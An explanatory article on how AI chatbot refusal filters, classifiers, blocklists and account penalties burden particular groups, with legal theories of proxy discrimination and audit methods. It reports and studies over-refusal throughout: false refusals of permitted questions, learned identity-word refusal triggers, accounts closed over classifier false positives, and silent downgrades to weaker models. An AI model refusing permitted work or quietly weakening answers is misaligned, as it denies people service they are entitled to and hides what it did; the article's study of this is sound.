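# Proxy discrimination in AI safety filters: when refusal rules about topics disadvantage particular people

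## How can a refusal rule about a topic end up falling on particular people?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini decline some requests. Their developers decide which subjects call for caution, such as biological weapons, hacking, sex, self-harm and contested politics, and build software that blocks or weakens answers on those subjects. A *topic-level rule* is a refusal rule that names a subject but no person or group, such as "do not explain how to grow dangerous bacteria". Such a rule can still have a *person-level effect*, meaning that a particular person or group gets worse service. If a chatbot refuses questions about anthrax, a cattle farmer in a district where the disease is common loses information that an accountant in the nearest city would rarely need.

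A refusal can burden the *requester*, who sends the request, or the *subject*, the person or group the request is about. When a teacher asks for a short history of Islam in Spain, the teacher is the requester and Muslims are the subject. A gay teenager who asks how to come out to his parents is both. Many of the refusals at issue are *false refusals*, which reject requests that the developer's own policy allows. For example, a chatbot whose policy permits advice on disease prevention declines to tell the farmer how to deal with a dead cow. But a refusal can also follow the policy exactly and still burden some people far more than others, because the policy itself is broad.

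### From a request to a refusal

Suppose the farmer asks how anthrax passes from a dead cow to the people who handle it. Up to six layers stand between that question and a full answer.

A refusal rule starts with a written policy, in which the developer sets out what the system may and may not help with. This policy would very likely allow the farmer's question, but published policies are a poor guide to practice. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (2025), a study of policies for generative AI tools and of users' complaints on Reddit, found that the policies were thorough about what moderation covers but usually vague about how it works or how a user can appeal. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues built a system to track refusals over time because the company policies behind them are opaque and change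 often.

The next layer is inside the model. Developers fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples) on harmful requests paired with refusals, until it declines similar requests. A plain yes or no works badly for a subject like anthrax, because the same facts can help a farmer or a poisoner. Older training methods classified users' intentions as good or bad, so OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method it calls safe-completions, which is based on whether the answer is safe. The farmer might then get a general answer without the laboratory detail. If the model also left out detail the farmer needed, without saying so, that would be a *silent downgrade*: a weaker answer, or a switch to a weaker model, that the user isn't told about.

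Developers measure false refusals at this layer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 0.978 for not over-refusing harmless biology prompts, slightly below the 0.989 of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its safety score on the most severe prompts rose from 0.943 to 0.998. These scores are averages over prompts, so 0.978 could mean that refusals are spread evenly across users or that they repeatedly fall on the same few.

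Separate classifiers form another layer. These are smaller AI systems that check both the request and the answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company's staff write rules that divide protected from permitted content, produce training examples from those rules, and train a classifier on them. They then set the boundary to include a safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless, so the developer knowingly accepts some false refusals. Because the classifier and the model are separate software, a developer can remove one without changing the other. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* from SecureBio, a biosecurity group, describes testing that model after OpenAI had disabled its biology filters.

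Blocklists are cruder, because the software only looks for matches to listed words, names or other strings. OpenAI includes them among its detection tools. A list that contained the word "anthrax" would block both the farmer's question and a bioterrorist's.

When a check fires, the system can pass the request to a weaker model instead of refusing. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes a visible version of this, in which a notice appears, the reply is labelled with the model that wrote it, and users can turn the switching off. OpenAI offers users of its coding tool Codex a retry with a faster, less capable model, and promises not to switch models without telling them.

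The last layer applies to the account. Under the same OpenAI scheme, an account that has recently sent many biology or cybersecurity requests that automated systems rate as potentially risky can temporarily face extra checks on *every* request, whatever its subject. A farmer who sends thirty questions during an outbreak could find that one about tractor insurance is slow too. OpenAI also applies a stricter refusal boundary in GPT-6 Astra to accounts it assesses as higher risk, and in the most serious cases it can close an account. Some people and institutions can avoid some of these layers through *trusted access*, a scheme that lifts a filter for those the developer has vetted, as when OpenAI approves a security firm for its Daybreak programme. OpenAI notes that approval does not by itself reduce refusals, because someone also has to enable Daybreak for the request.

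All this can differ between a chatbot's app and its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to send requests to the same model. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes some filters whose thresholds API customers can adjust and others that are fixed. Anthropic's own apps switch to a weaker model automatically when a request is blocked, but API customers have to set up the switch, and until they do, a blocked request stops. So the farmer might get an answer in one product and an error in another, even though both use the same model.

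It is hard to say how large such differences are in practice. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both the web and the API in October 2025. They concluded that the web versions moderate more, but their raters hardly agreed on how much. An AI judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, found the web answer more restricted in 78 of the 100 ChatGPT pairs, while the two human raters, both co-authors, found the web answer more restricted in 3 pairs and the API answer more restricted in 1. A trained classifier marked Gemini's API answers as restricted more often than its web answers. The channel clearly changed the replies (ChatGPT's were about twice as long on the web), but the human ratings give little support for a large gap in what people may ask.

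### Words for unequal refusal

The law forbids discrimination only on certain traits, called *protected characteristics*, such as race, sex, religion or disability. Owning cattle, for example, is not a protected characteristic. A *proxy* is a feature that looks neutral but carries information about a protected characteristic, as a first name usually does about sex.

*Disparate treatment*, which European lawyers call direct discrimination, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. A company would do this if it ordered its chatbot to give curter answers to users who mention that they are Muslim. *Disparate impact*, or indirect discrimination in Europe, occurs when a neutral rule burdens a protected group more and lacks an adequate justification. A ban on every mention of breasts, meant to keep out pornography, could qualify because it would also block women who ask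 about breast cancer. A *less discriminatory alternative* is a rule that serves the same purpose about as well but burdens groups less unequally, such as a filter that blocks pornography but allows medical questions.

A difference in refusal rates between two groups can have two components. The *exposure gap* arises because one group asks about the filtered topic more often, as farmers do about anthrax. The *sensitivity gap* arises because the filter refuses one group more often for equivalent requests, as it would if it allowed the question about the dead cow from a farmer called Mary but blocked it from a farmer called Fatima. Auditors look for the sensitivity gap with a *paired test*, which sends the same request many times and changes only the identity cue, in this case the name. Because the request stays the same, a paired test can't measure the exposure gap, and a filter that passes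 every such test could still refuse farmers many times as often as accountants.

A rule about a topic can affect particular people in at least four ways, which differ in which gap they create and whom they disadvantage.

### Identity words as a shortcut for harm

The oldest of the four comes from software that scored online comments for toxicity. Early versions of Google's Perspective API rated comments as more toxic if they contained words like "Black", "Muslim" or "gay". *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness and safety in AI, explains that those words appeared disproportionately in abusive comments in the training data, so the classifier flagged neutral and supportive comments as well. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) gives the same account of toxicity classifiers in general, and cites Dixon and colleagues (2018)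 and Sap and colleagues (2019) among the early work documenting such bias. Nobody had written a rule against gay people, but the classifier treated the word "gay" as a statistical clue to the abuse it was meant to detect.

Refusal training can create shortcuts in much the same way. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) took harmful training requests and removed only the harmful part. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one for steps to open a filing cabinet legally. They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that had rarely refused anything. After training on harmful examples alone, its refusal rate on the cleaned-up requests rose from under 4% to 100%. When ordinary harmless examples carried four-fifths of the weight in training, it still refused 71%. It refused less often as the researchers reworded the requests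 to resemble the originals less, down to 45% for the loosest paraphrase. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) points to the same mechanism. Each training step on a toxic prompt also shifts the model's behaviour on other prompts in proportion to their similarity, and the similarity between toxic prompts and merely toxic-looking ones was high throughout.

The effect sizes will not carry over to commercial systems. Xue and colleagues worked with small, older open models, and one of their set-ups left a model refusing 96% of school mathematics problems, which no company would release. They also did not test identity words. But the logic does carry over. If the harmful examples in a training set often mention Muslims and the harmless ones seldom do, the word "Muslim" becomes one of the cues for refusal, even in a harmless request. Their remedy fits this explanation. They built 248 harmless examples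 from the cues that remained after the harmful content was removed, and these cut refusals of mathematics problems to about 1%, which some 22,000 generic examples had failed to do.

The best recent test suggests that current classifiers mostly do not react to the bare identity word. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) gave four language models from Chinese developers 421 sentence templates, each filled in for seven groups (women, Muslims and disabled people among them), and asked whether each sentence was hate speech. In the raw results, one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Most of that difference disappeared when Wang and Song compared identical sentences, leaving an excess of 3.6 percentage points with a wide margin of error. Eight of the model's 13 false alarms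 about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the group now use among themselves. A larger identity effect was in missed hate speech, where two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 points. The result is evidence against a crude version of the shortcut, but it doesn't rule the shortcut out in chatbots, because these models were labelling hate speech in English test sentences rather than refusing requests.

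Where the shortcut does operate, it first harms the group being discussed, because information about the group becomes harder for everyone to get. It also harms members of the group as requesters, since people write about their own lives. When the trigger is a plain identity word, this second harm is a sensitivity gap, because replacing "Muslim" with "Lutheran" changes the answer. Reclaimed slurs are less clear-cut. A filter that blocks a slur no matter who types it treats all users alike, but the burden falls on the group because its members use the word more, which is a difference in exposure. Dialect is a matter of sensitivity. Wang and Song cite earlier findings that deployed classifiers over-flag African American Vernacular English, which penalises writers for how they phrase a harmless thought.

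### What the system knows about the requester

A chatbot produces its answer from all the text it has been given, and the latest message may be a small part of that. Many products add notes from earlier conversations, uploaded files and search results. Anthropic tells users that its safety checks cover this material too, so text they never typed can trigger a block. If the farmer once mentioned growing up in Iraq, that fact may be in the same input as the question about anthrax. No rule connects the two, but a model could connect them if they were associated in its training data.

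Developers already openly make some refusals depend on who the user seems to be, and explain why. OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra to apply tighter limits on sexual content, eating disorders, graphic violence and several other matters when a user is "known or predicted to be under 18". This is a rule about a group rather than a topic, and few would object to its purpose. But it means that the same request can get different answers depending on a trait the system has inferred, and an adult wrongly predicted to be under 18 gets a minor's limits. The stricter boundary for higher-risk accounts raises a similar worry. If any signal behind the risk rating correlates with nationality or religion, the refusals will too.

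Here the requester bears the harm, and the gap is one of sensitivity, since the question is the same and only the asker differs. Evidence about how a model treats the subjects of requests doesn't show how it treats requesters. A model might write freely about Iraqis yet refuse more requests from Iraqis, or the reverse. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) studies requests *about* demographic groups and explicitly distinguishes them from requests sent in the persona of a group's member.

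### Who needs the topic

Even a filter that takes no shortcuts and ignores who the user is can affect some people more than others, because people ask about different things. Work is the most visible reason. When OpenAI introduced automated monitoring for cyber misuse around its GPT-5.3-Codex model, it acknowledged that developers and security professionals might feel the effects while it adjusted its classifiers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) goes further and concedes that the newer safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, some of it with no obvious link to cybersecurity. Health also matters, because people who are ill ask more about symptoms and lab results, which the first biology filter on Claude Fable 5 often caught. Another factor is a person's country. Dai and colleagues illustrate their tracking system with the replies that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, gave in February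 and April 2025 when asked to repeat Wikipedia's text on Taiwan. A restriction on that topic affects people in Taiwan more than most others, for whom it is an occasional nuisance, because it limits what they can ask about their home.

When a system penalizes accounts as well as blocking questions, frequent askers are more exposed than a count of blocked questions would suggest. Someone who asks about a filtered topic once a year may lose one answer, while someone who asks daily may cross a threshold after which the system also slows or restricts requests on other topics, or closes the account. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a user of OpenAI's community forum, tanwe, reports losing an account for "Cyber Abuse". tanwe says they recruit staff for cybersecurity firms and had pasted candidates' résumés, full of phrases like "penetration testing" and "exploit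 development", into ChatGPT to sort them. OpenAI moved the complaint to a private support ticket, so the public thread doesn't confirm the cause. If the report is accurate, tanwe lost the service because of other people's job histories, without ever having asked for help with an attack.

This is a clear example of the exposure gap, and it affects the people making the requests. Trusted access is better suited to narrowing this gap than the others, but it mainly helps people whose employers can vouch for them. OpenAI's biology scheme is for eligible researchers at approved organisations, so a vaccine laboratory can apply, but the farmer and the patient have no obvious way to get access. The difference also matters legally, because serious illness often counts as a disability, whereas penetration testing is just an occupation.

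### A name that other people share

Blocklists can include people's names. A developer might add a name after a legal complaint, or because the model kept falsely accusing that person of crimes. The software matches only the text of the name, so the block affects everyone who shares it. This became clear in late 2024, when ChatGPT stopped mid-reply at a handful of personal names.

Blocking a name also affects other people who share it. As subjects, they are affected because nobody can use the chatbot to look them up, summarise their published work or draft a reference for them. They are also affected as requesters when they paste in a CV or an email with their own signature. In both roles, the disadvantage comes from the filter's sensitivity to the name, since the same CV under another name would go through. It may affect only one person, in which case comparing group averages will not reveal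 it. It can also affect a group, because names can indicate sex, ethnicity and religion. Some communities share a small stock of names, so blocking one common Vietnamese or Sikh name would affect far more bystanders than blocking a rare one.

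## When does a rule about a topic count as discrimination by proxy?

Writers on discrimination say that a rule must have more than a disparate impact to count as *proxy discrimination*, but they disagree about what else is required. Three hypothetical filters make their answers easier to compare.

The *virology filter* refuses questions about how viruses grow, spread and change, because some answers could help someone build a weapon. The *sexual-health filter* is meant to block pornography, but it is so broad that it also blocks questions about contraception, infections and gender transition. The *region filter* raises the risk score of requests in certain languages or from certain countries, because a large share of past misuse came from them, and refuses requests that score too high. Each filter burdens a protected group. People with HIV or hepatitis B have more reason than most to ask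 about viruses, transgender people lose advice on hormones and surgery, and speakers of the listed languages get refusals that English speakers avoid.

### Rules that work because of whom they catch

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, set two conditions for proxy discrimination. A practice that looks neutral must disproportionately harm members of a protected group, and that effect must be "at least in part" why the practice is useful to whoever adopts it. A firm can meet the second condition on purpose, as American lenders did through redlining, the refusal to serve mostly Black neighbourhoods. It can also do so unknowingly, when the protected trait predicts what the firm wants to know and no permitted data capture the same information more directly.

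Their example is a life insurer whose AI charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have access to tests for BRCA variants, which are strong predictors of certain cancers. Members are relatively likely to have a family history of these cancers, and the AI uses membership for that reason, so membership is a proxy for genetic information. It is probably not a proxy for race, even if most of the people who pay more are Black, because it would predict claims just as well in a model that already took race into account.

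Statistically, the test is whether a feature still helps to predict an outcome once the protected trait is added to the model. If it doesn't, its predictive power came from the trait. Fagan's *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* gives a toy example of a bank that may not refuse loans to people for being divorced. In the bank's model, a change of surname and the number of joint bank accounts each explain half of the variation in defaults. When a statistician adds marital status, it explains all of the variation, and the contribution of the other two features falls to zero.

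The virology filter does not meet the second condition. It blocks answers because of their content, and a recipe for growing a virus is equally dangerous whether or not the person asking has hepatitis. The sexual-health filter, as described, doesn't meet it either. Blocking questions about transition does nothing to keep out pornography, so the harm to transgender people is a by-product. The case would be harder if a developer widened the filter to avoid political disputes about transgender people, since the wider filter would then be useful partly because of its link to them.

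Whether the region filter discriminates by proxy depends on why a language predicts misuse. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is an attack overall, but one in 1,000 requests in Persian is. If Iranians who write in English attack just as often as those who write in Persian, and Persian speakers from elsewhere do not, the language predicts attacks only because it indicates where people come from, and the filter discriminates by proxy. If instead attackers of every nationality translate their requests into Persian because the model's safety training is weaker in that language, Persian predicts attacks among people of any origin, and the filter merely has a disparate impact on Iranians. The filter could run the same code and refuse the same requests in both cases.

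Prince and Schwarcz also argue that removing obvious proxies does little good where the trait itself is predictive, because an AI will find less obvious ones. A classifier that no longer receives a user's region might use spelling habits or the time a message arrives instead. Better data help more, because a developer that can see what an account has asked for has less need to guess from its language.

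### Why no single definition has won

Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compared earlier definitions and found that they rest on different relationships: statistical association, cause and effect, or intention. The loosest definition requires only that a feature could be used to predict the protected trait, which Tschantz calls the feature's *capacity*. Almost any feature has some capacity, and the amount depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a feature that is uncorrelated with a trait worldwide, strongly correlated with it in the United States, uncorrelated in Georgia and strongly correlated in Atlanta. If a hiring tool is sold worldwide but used mostly in Atlanta, it is not obvious which population should be used to judge it.

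This matters for the region filter because combining two features can reveal a trait that neither reveals alone. The language someone speaks at home is a much better predictor of whether they are an immigrant once you know the country. Speaking Persian at home usually indicates an immigrant family in Stockholm, but not in Tehran. A filter that weighs language and location together can therefore single out a minority.

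Defining a proxy by association alone also covers too many cases. A genetic test for the sickle-cell variant correlates with race, yet Tschantz finds it odd to call the test a proxy for race when a doctor uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia, because the gene bears on the disease far more directly than race does. The virology filter is similar because its topic bears directly on the hazard, so the topic's correlation with illness is irrelevant.

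Causal definitions have their own gaps. One group of researchers requires the proxy to be an effect of the protected trait. Tschantz offers a counterexample in which an employer who wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs asks applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Their willingness would work well as a proxy for low costs, even though neither causes the other, because both come from good health. Other causal definitions require only that changing the feature changes the decision. All three filters meet that condition, because the topic or the language triggers the refusal. Definitions based on intention depend on why someone chose the feature, so they miss accidental discrimination and include failed attempts to discriminate.

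Tschantz concludes that no set of these relationships is clearly necessary and sufficient for proxy discrimination. The term fits better as more of them hold and as they hold more strongly, with no firm cut-off. By that measure, the virology filter is the weakest candidate of the three and the region filter is the strongest, because language predicts origin and changes the score, and the system may be using language in place of missing information about origin. Tschantz doubts that anyone could ban proxy discrimination as such, because the ban would have to use an artificially narrow definition or forbid almost all classification.

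Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, instead sorts the definitions into statistical, historical and intentional accounts, and finds a counterexample to each. Against Prince and Schwarcz, she describes a bank whose algorithm has no data on race but relies on postcodes, and so turns away many Black and Latino borrowers. Postcodes also reflect wealth and income, so they would still predict repayment after controlling for race. She argues that Prince and Schwarcz's test would therefore not count this as proxy discrimination, though many people would see it as a plain case. The objection is weaker than it seems, because Hellman restates the test as asking whether a feature is predictive *only* through the protected trait. Prince and Schwarcz wrote "at least in part", so the bank could still fail their test if race explained some of the postcodes' predictive power that wealth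 and income did not.

Historical accounts explain the bank case better. The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson, whom Hellman discusses, holds that a feature is a proxy for a group when it picks out the group's members because of past discrimination against them. Her account would not cover the Facebook group, since people at genetic risk would seek each other out even in a society that had always treated them well. But it could cover the sexual-health filter. If a classifier groups gender transition with pornography because censors and publishers long treated transgender people as obscene, that history explains the refusal, even though the developer gains nothing from it.

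American constitutional law uses the intentional account. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave military veterans a lifetime preference for state jobs, at a time when 97.7% of veterans were men. The Court held that this was sex discrimination only if the legislature had chosen it because of its effect on women, and not merely in spite of it. Hellman points out that machine learning would almost never discriminate by proxy under this account. The region filter would count as proxy discrimination if an engineer had added a language to target a nationality, but not if the classifier had learned the same weight for that language from data.

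### Treating a topic as though it were a trait

Hellman thinks all three accounts describe real uses of the word, and that nothing can settle which is correct. She asks instead whether we should demand the same strong justification for using this feature as for using the protected trait itself. Her answer depends on two further disputes.

Whether a rule counts as discrimination by proxy depends partly on what "because of" means. Hellman imagines an employer who sincerely rejects race as a reason but unconsciously rates a Black applicant as less qualified. The employer has discriminated by race if discrimination depends on what caused his decision, but not if it depends on the reasons he acted on. A classifier has no reasons in this sense, so someone who thinks discrimination depends on reasons will find proxy discrimination in a filter only where a person put it there.

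The other dispute is about why the law protects some traits and not others. Hellman herself thinks that treating people differently by race or sex is especially likely to demean them, so a feature counts as a proxy for such a trait if it is causally connected to the trait and carries a similar message. An algorithm that marks down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, is using a proxy for sex. A university that favours applicants whose parents had no degree is not using a proxy for race, even if it wants more Black students, because the preference does not demean anyone as a racial preference might. Postcodes are harder to classify because of redlining.

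The virology filter passes Hellman's standard, because nobody takes a refusal about viruses as an insult to people with hepatitis. The sexual-health filter may fail it, since a refusal that puts someone's transition in the same category as pornography could well demean them. The region filter may also fail if its users know that they came under suspicion because of their language. But refusals often come without a reason, and users may not notice a silent downgrade. It is hard to say what such treatment expresses, and Hellman's account can't be applied to filters with any confidence until that is settled.

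Gamal (2026), in *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, doubts that the question has a technical answer at all. She shows that American courts call features proxies for race without a consistent reason:

- In *Rice v. Cayetano*, the Supreme Court held that Hawaii had used ancestry as a proxy for race when it limited certain elections to descendants of the islands' inhabitants in 1778. Some white residents qualified and some Polynesians did not, but the Court thought the overlap close enough.
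- In *Williams v. Dart*, Black defendants sued a Chicago sheriff who kept them in jail after judges had granted them bail. An appeals court accepted neighbourhood and arrest history as plausible proxies for race, but not the pending charge, although charges correlate with race too.
- In *EEOC v. Catastrophe Management Solutions*, an employer withdrew a job offer because a Black woman would not cut off her locks. Another appeals court found no racial discrimination, since a hairstyle is not an immutable trait.

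The reasoning about hairstyles would excuse the region filter because people can change the language they use, but under the reasoning about neighbourhoods, a claim against the filter could at least go forward.

Gamal's deeper objection is that race cannot be subtracted from its proxies. Courts and census officials once used ancestry, hair and place of residence to decide what race a person was, so these features are part of what race has meant. Prince and Schwarcz ask whether a feature still predicts anything after controlling for race. If Gamal is right, they are wrong to assume that race can be separated from such features. For example, it is hard to say what being Iranian consists of once language, birthplace and family are held constant.

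Gamal also asks who gets to decide. In a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta agreed to stop offering housing advertisers categories "semantically or conceptually related" to protected groups. She complains that the company can still build new groups under other names, and argues that sorting people to distribute opportunities unequally is itself a kind of racialisation. A developer's tier of high-risk accounts might fit that description. But her argument is too broad to use as a test, because it would make nearly any group that software treats worse a racial category. It is more persuasive as a warning that engineers already make these judgments, mostly in private.

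### Criteria that only one group can meet

European law treats the use of a criterion as direct discrimination when the criterion is closely enough bound to a protected characteristic. As Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues explain in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), a defendant can justify indirect discrimination by showing a proportionate aim, but can almost never justify direct discrimination. They propose that a claimant show that there is an "inextricable link" between the criterion and the characteristic, and that the criterion significantly influenced the result.

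The leading case is *Dekker* (1990). Inclusive Employers' *Landmark Case* recounts that a youth training centre thought Ms Dekker the best candidate for an instructor job but turned her down because she was pregnant and it could not afford to cover her leave. The European Court of Justice found direct sex discrimination, because only women can be refused a job for being pregnant. Human Rights Guide's *Case C-177/88 Dekker* adds that the employer's financial loss did not justify the refusal. The court again found direct discrimination in *Mahlburg* (2000), even though the refusal had a safety purpose. According to CMS's *Refusal to employ a pregnant woman contrary to Directive 76/207*, a German hospital employer refused a pregnant nurse a permanent post because the law barred pregnant women from work with harmful substances.

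*Mahlburg* should worry developers who expect a safety reason to answer every complaint of discrimination. But the women in *Mahlburg* and *Dekker* were denied jobs because they were pregnant, whereas a topic filter responds to the request, whoever makes it. A rule against questions about medicines in pregnancy blocks a pregnant woman, her husband and a pharmacist alike. *Dekker* fits much better if a chatbot has learned from earlier conversations that a user is pregnant and therefore refuses to answer her question about weightlifting, when it would answer the same question for anyone else.

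British courts have tried to make the link between a criterion and a protected characteristic more precise. In *James v Eastleigh*, a council gave free swimming to people who had reached the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The policy did not mention sex, but everyone it disadvantaged between 60 and 64 was a man, so it was direct discrimination. Weerts and colleagues call this test "exact correspondence". Everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected characteristic, though it need not disadvantage everyone who has it. A developer could make the council's mistake by borrowing a criterion from the law, for example by limiting sexual-health advice to users above the local age of consent in a country where that age is higher for gay men.

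None of the three filters, taken as a whole, passes the British test. Many healthy people ask about viruses, and many heterosexual people ask about infections. Even the refusals about transition affect parents, doctors and journalists, and a single blocked doctor might break the correspondence. A narrower rule that stopped only people asking how to begin their own transition would come much closer to passing.

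The EU's court is less strict about how closely a rule must match a protected group. In *WABE*, it held that a workplace ban on all visible religious, political and philosophical symbols was not direct discrimination, because anyone may have a religion or belief. A ban on only large, conspicuous symbols could be, because some religions require a head covering, even though someone might also wear a large political badge. The same reasoning could apply to a filter that targets requests to transition, even if a few people outside the protected group make them. EU case law is less helpful to people affected by the region filter, because the court held in *Jyske Finans* that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish their ethnic origin. A combination of features might, as Weerts and colleagues suggest. For example, a score that rises only for requests in Yiddish from Stamford Hill,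 a London district with a large Hasidic community, would affect almost nobody but Jews.

### The message and the messenger

The British case closest to a refusal rule is *Lee v Ashers Baking* (2018). In May 2014 Gareth Lee, a gay man, ordered a cake with the slogan "Support Gay Marriage" from a Northern Irish bakery, as Law & Religion UK's *‘Gay cakes’* (2018) recounts. The bakery took the order, but the owners then refused it because of their religious beliefs. The UK Supreme Court held unanimously that this was not direct discrimination. The bakers objected to the message and, as Human Rights Law Centre's *Bakery’s refusal to supply cake with messages supporting gay marriage not discriminatory* explains, would have refused it to any customer. In a passage that The Christian Institute's *Ashers Baking Company* reproduces, the court added that support for gay marriage "is not a proxy for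 any particular sexual orientation", because people of all orientations support it.

The court found the claim about political opinion harder, because a customer's political opinions are more closely connected to the slogan he wants on his cake than his sexual orientation is. It resolved that claim by interpreting the law so that it did not force the bakers to express a view they disagreed with.

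*Ashers* clearly helps a developer whose chatbot refuses to write slogans for one side of a political dispute, whoever asks. It helps less when the chatbot refuses information that people want for their own lives. A straight ally can want a cake supporting gay marriage as much as a gay man can, but hardly anyone except a transgender person needs to know how to start hormones for their own transition. Stoughton (2018), then acting director of the civil-liberties group Liberty, argued in *Case Comment* that the decision is "bound by its facts" and cited *Bull v Hall* (2013). In that case, the same court ruled against Christian hoteliers who let double rooms only to married couples and so turned away two men in a civil partnership. Same-sex couples could not marry at the time, so no gay couple could meet the hoteliers' criterion.

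The American counterpart is *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023). Lorie Smith, a web designer in Colorado, wanted to make wedding websites, but not for same-sex weddings. She and the state agreed that she would serve gay clients in other work and that her websites were expressive. The US Supreme Court held 6–3 that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred Colorado from forcing her to create messages she disagreed with. The dissenters saw a business refusing a service to a class of customers. The majority did not rule that refusing a message can never be discrimination. Because the decision rested on protection of speech, it applies to a chatbot only if the chatbot's answers count as the developer's own expression. Even then, a developer who blocks virology questions because the information is dangerous is not objecting to a message as Smith did.

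### Targeting what a group does

Two more American cases concern activities or treatments that only some people need. In *Bray v. Alexandria Women's Health Clinic* (1993), abortion clinics sued protesters who had blocked their entrances. The clinics relied on a nineteenth-century law against conspiracies that target a class of people, and argued that opposing abortion meant hostility to women. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, accepted that some activities are disfavoured so irrationally that a court can presume hostility towards the people who engage in them: "A tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews." But he held that abortion was different because people have common and respectable reasons for opposing it that are unrelated to their view of women.

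The remark suggests asking whether someone with nothing against the group would still want the rule. The virology filter passes this test easily. The sexual-health filter also passes when it blocks explicit material, but its refusals become harder to explain the further they move from such material. If it also blocked questions about changing the name on a passport after transition, concern about pornography could not explain that. However, the test only helps infer intent, and a badly trained classifier can produce absurd refusals that nobody intended.

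*United States v. Skrmetti* (2025) is less favourable to users. Tennessee banned puberty blockers and hormones for minors to treat gender dysphoria but allowed them for other conditions. The Supreme Court upheld the ban by six votes to three, holding that the law classified patients by age and medical use, not by sex or transgender status. The majority acknowledged that only transgender minors would seek the banned treatments, but said that the minors who could still get the drugs for other purposes included transgender people too. The dissenters replied that the law did classify by sex, because a boy could take testosterone to develop a typically male body and a girl could not.

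The majority's reasoning in *Skrmetti* is nearly the reverse of that in *James v Eastleigh*. The British court found direct discrimination because everyone who lost out was a man, even though both women and older men swam free. The American majority thought it decisive that the favoured group was mixed. On that reasoning, the sexual-health filter's refusal to answer questions about transition would be a rule about a subject. On the dissenters' reasoning, it would matter whether the chatbot explains testosterone gel to a man with low testosterone but not to a transgender man. *Skrmetti* interprets a constitutional limit on governments, so it does not bind a private developer, but judges may borrow its logic when they interpret the statutes that do bind developers.

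### The three filters on each view

The table applies each view to the filters described at the start, where there is no evidence that anyone meant to exclude a group. "Impact only" means a disparate impact that the developer may be able to justify.

| View | Virology filter | Sexual-health filter, for questions about transition | Region filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prince and Schwarcz | Impact only | Impact only | Proxy discrimination if language predicts misuse through origin; otherwise impact only |
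| Tschantz, by degree | Weak case for proxy discrimination | Moderate case | Strongest case |
| Historical account | Impact only | Proxy discrimination if old prejudice shaped the category | Proxy discrimination if old prejudice shaped the risk data |
| Intentional account (*Feeney*) | None | None | None, unless someone chose the language to reach a nationality |
| Hellman's own account | Impact only | Plausibly proxy discrimination | Plausibly proxy discrimination |
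| Gamal | No fixed answer | No fixed answer | Closest to racial sorting |
| British "exact correspondence" | Impact only | Impact only, but direct discrimination if the rule stops only transgender people | Impact only |
| EU "inextricable link" | Impact only | Arguably direct discrimination if the rule targets transition | Impact only, unless combined features single out one ethnic group |
| *Skrmetti* majority | None | None | None, unless language is a pretext for origin |

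The verdict on the virology filter is much the same under every view, so objections to it should probably focus on its breadth and justification rather than on proxies. Whether the region filter counts as discrimination by proxy depends on why a language predicts misuse, and usually only the developer has the data to find out.

The views differ most on the sexual-health filter, but a court might not need to choose among them. Fagan would have the law look for a less discriminatory alternative and judge it by how little it relies on proxies. A narrower filter that worked equally well would be better, whether or not the original counted as proxy discrimination.

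## How can unequal refusal be measured, for a group and for one named person?

To show that a filter refuses some people more than others, an auditor has to decide what counts as a refusal and then find sets of requests that can be compared fairly. Small choices at either step can create or hide a difference in refusal rates.

### Refusals, half-answers and worse answers

The clearest outcome is a full refusal, where the chatbot declines and gives nothing useful. Many replies fall between that and a full answer, so *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* reports separate rates for refusal, partial refusal and compliance. *VISTA* (2026), an audit of models that answer questions about pictures of people, divides refusals into blank replies, general disclaimers about judging by appearance, and explicit statements that the model won't describe the person. Such fine categories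 need many refusals, and four of the six models refused too rarely (at most 2.2% of the time) for their refusals to be broken down this way.

A chatbot can also delay an answer by asking for clarification. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), which compares users who state their identity with users who reveal it through dialect, counts these requests as denials of service. That would be unfair if the chatbot had a good reason to ask, but the underlying prompts were identical in every condition, and the chatbots asked for clarification disproportionately when users had stated their identity.

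Audits need to count disclaimers that come before an answer separately from refusals. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, gave three small open models prompts about Americans and North Koreans. In one dataset, one model refused 20 of 60 prompts about Americans and 43 of 60 about North Koreans, while the other two refused none. But the three models together began 28 answers about Americans and 8 about North Koreans with a reminder that they were AIs. Counting those answers as refusals would bring the totals to 48 and 51, and the gap would almost disappear.

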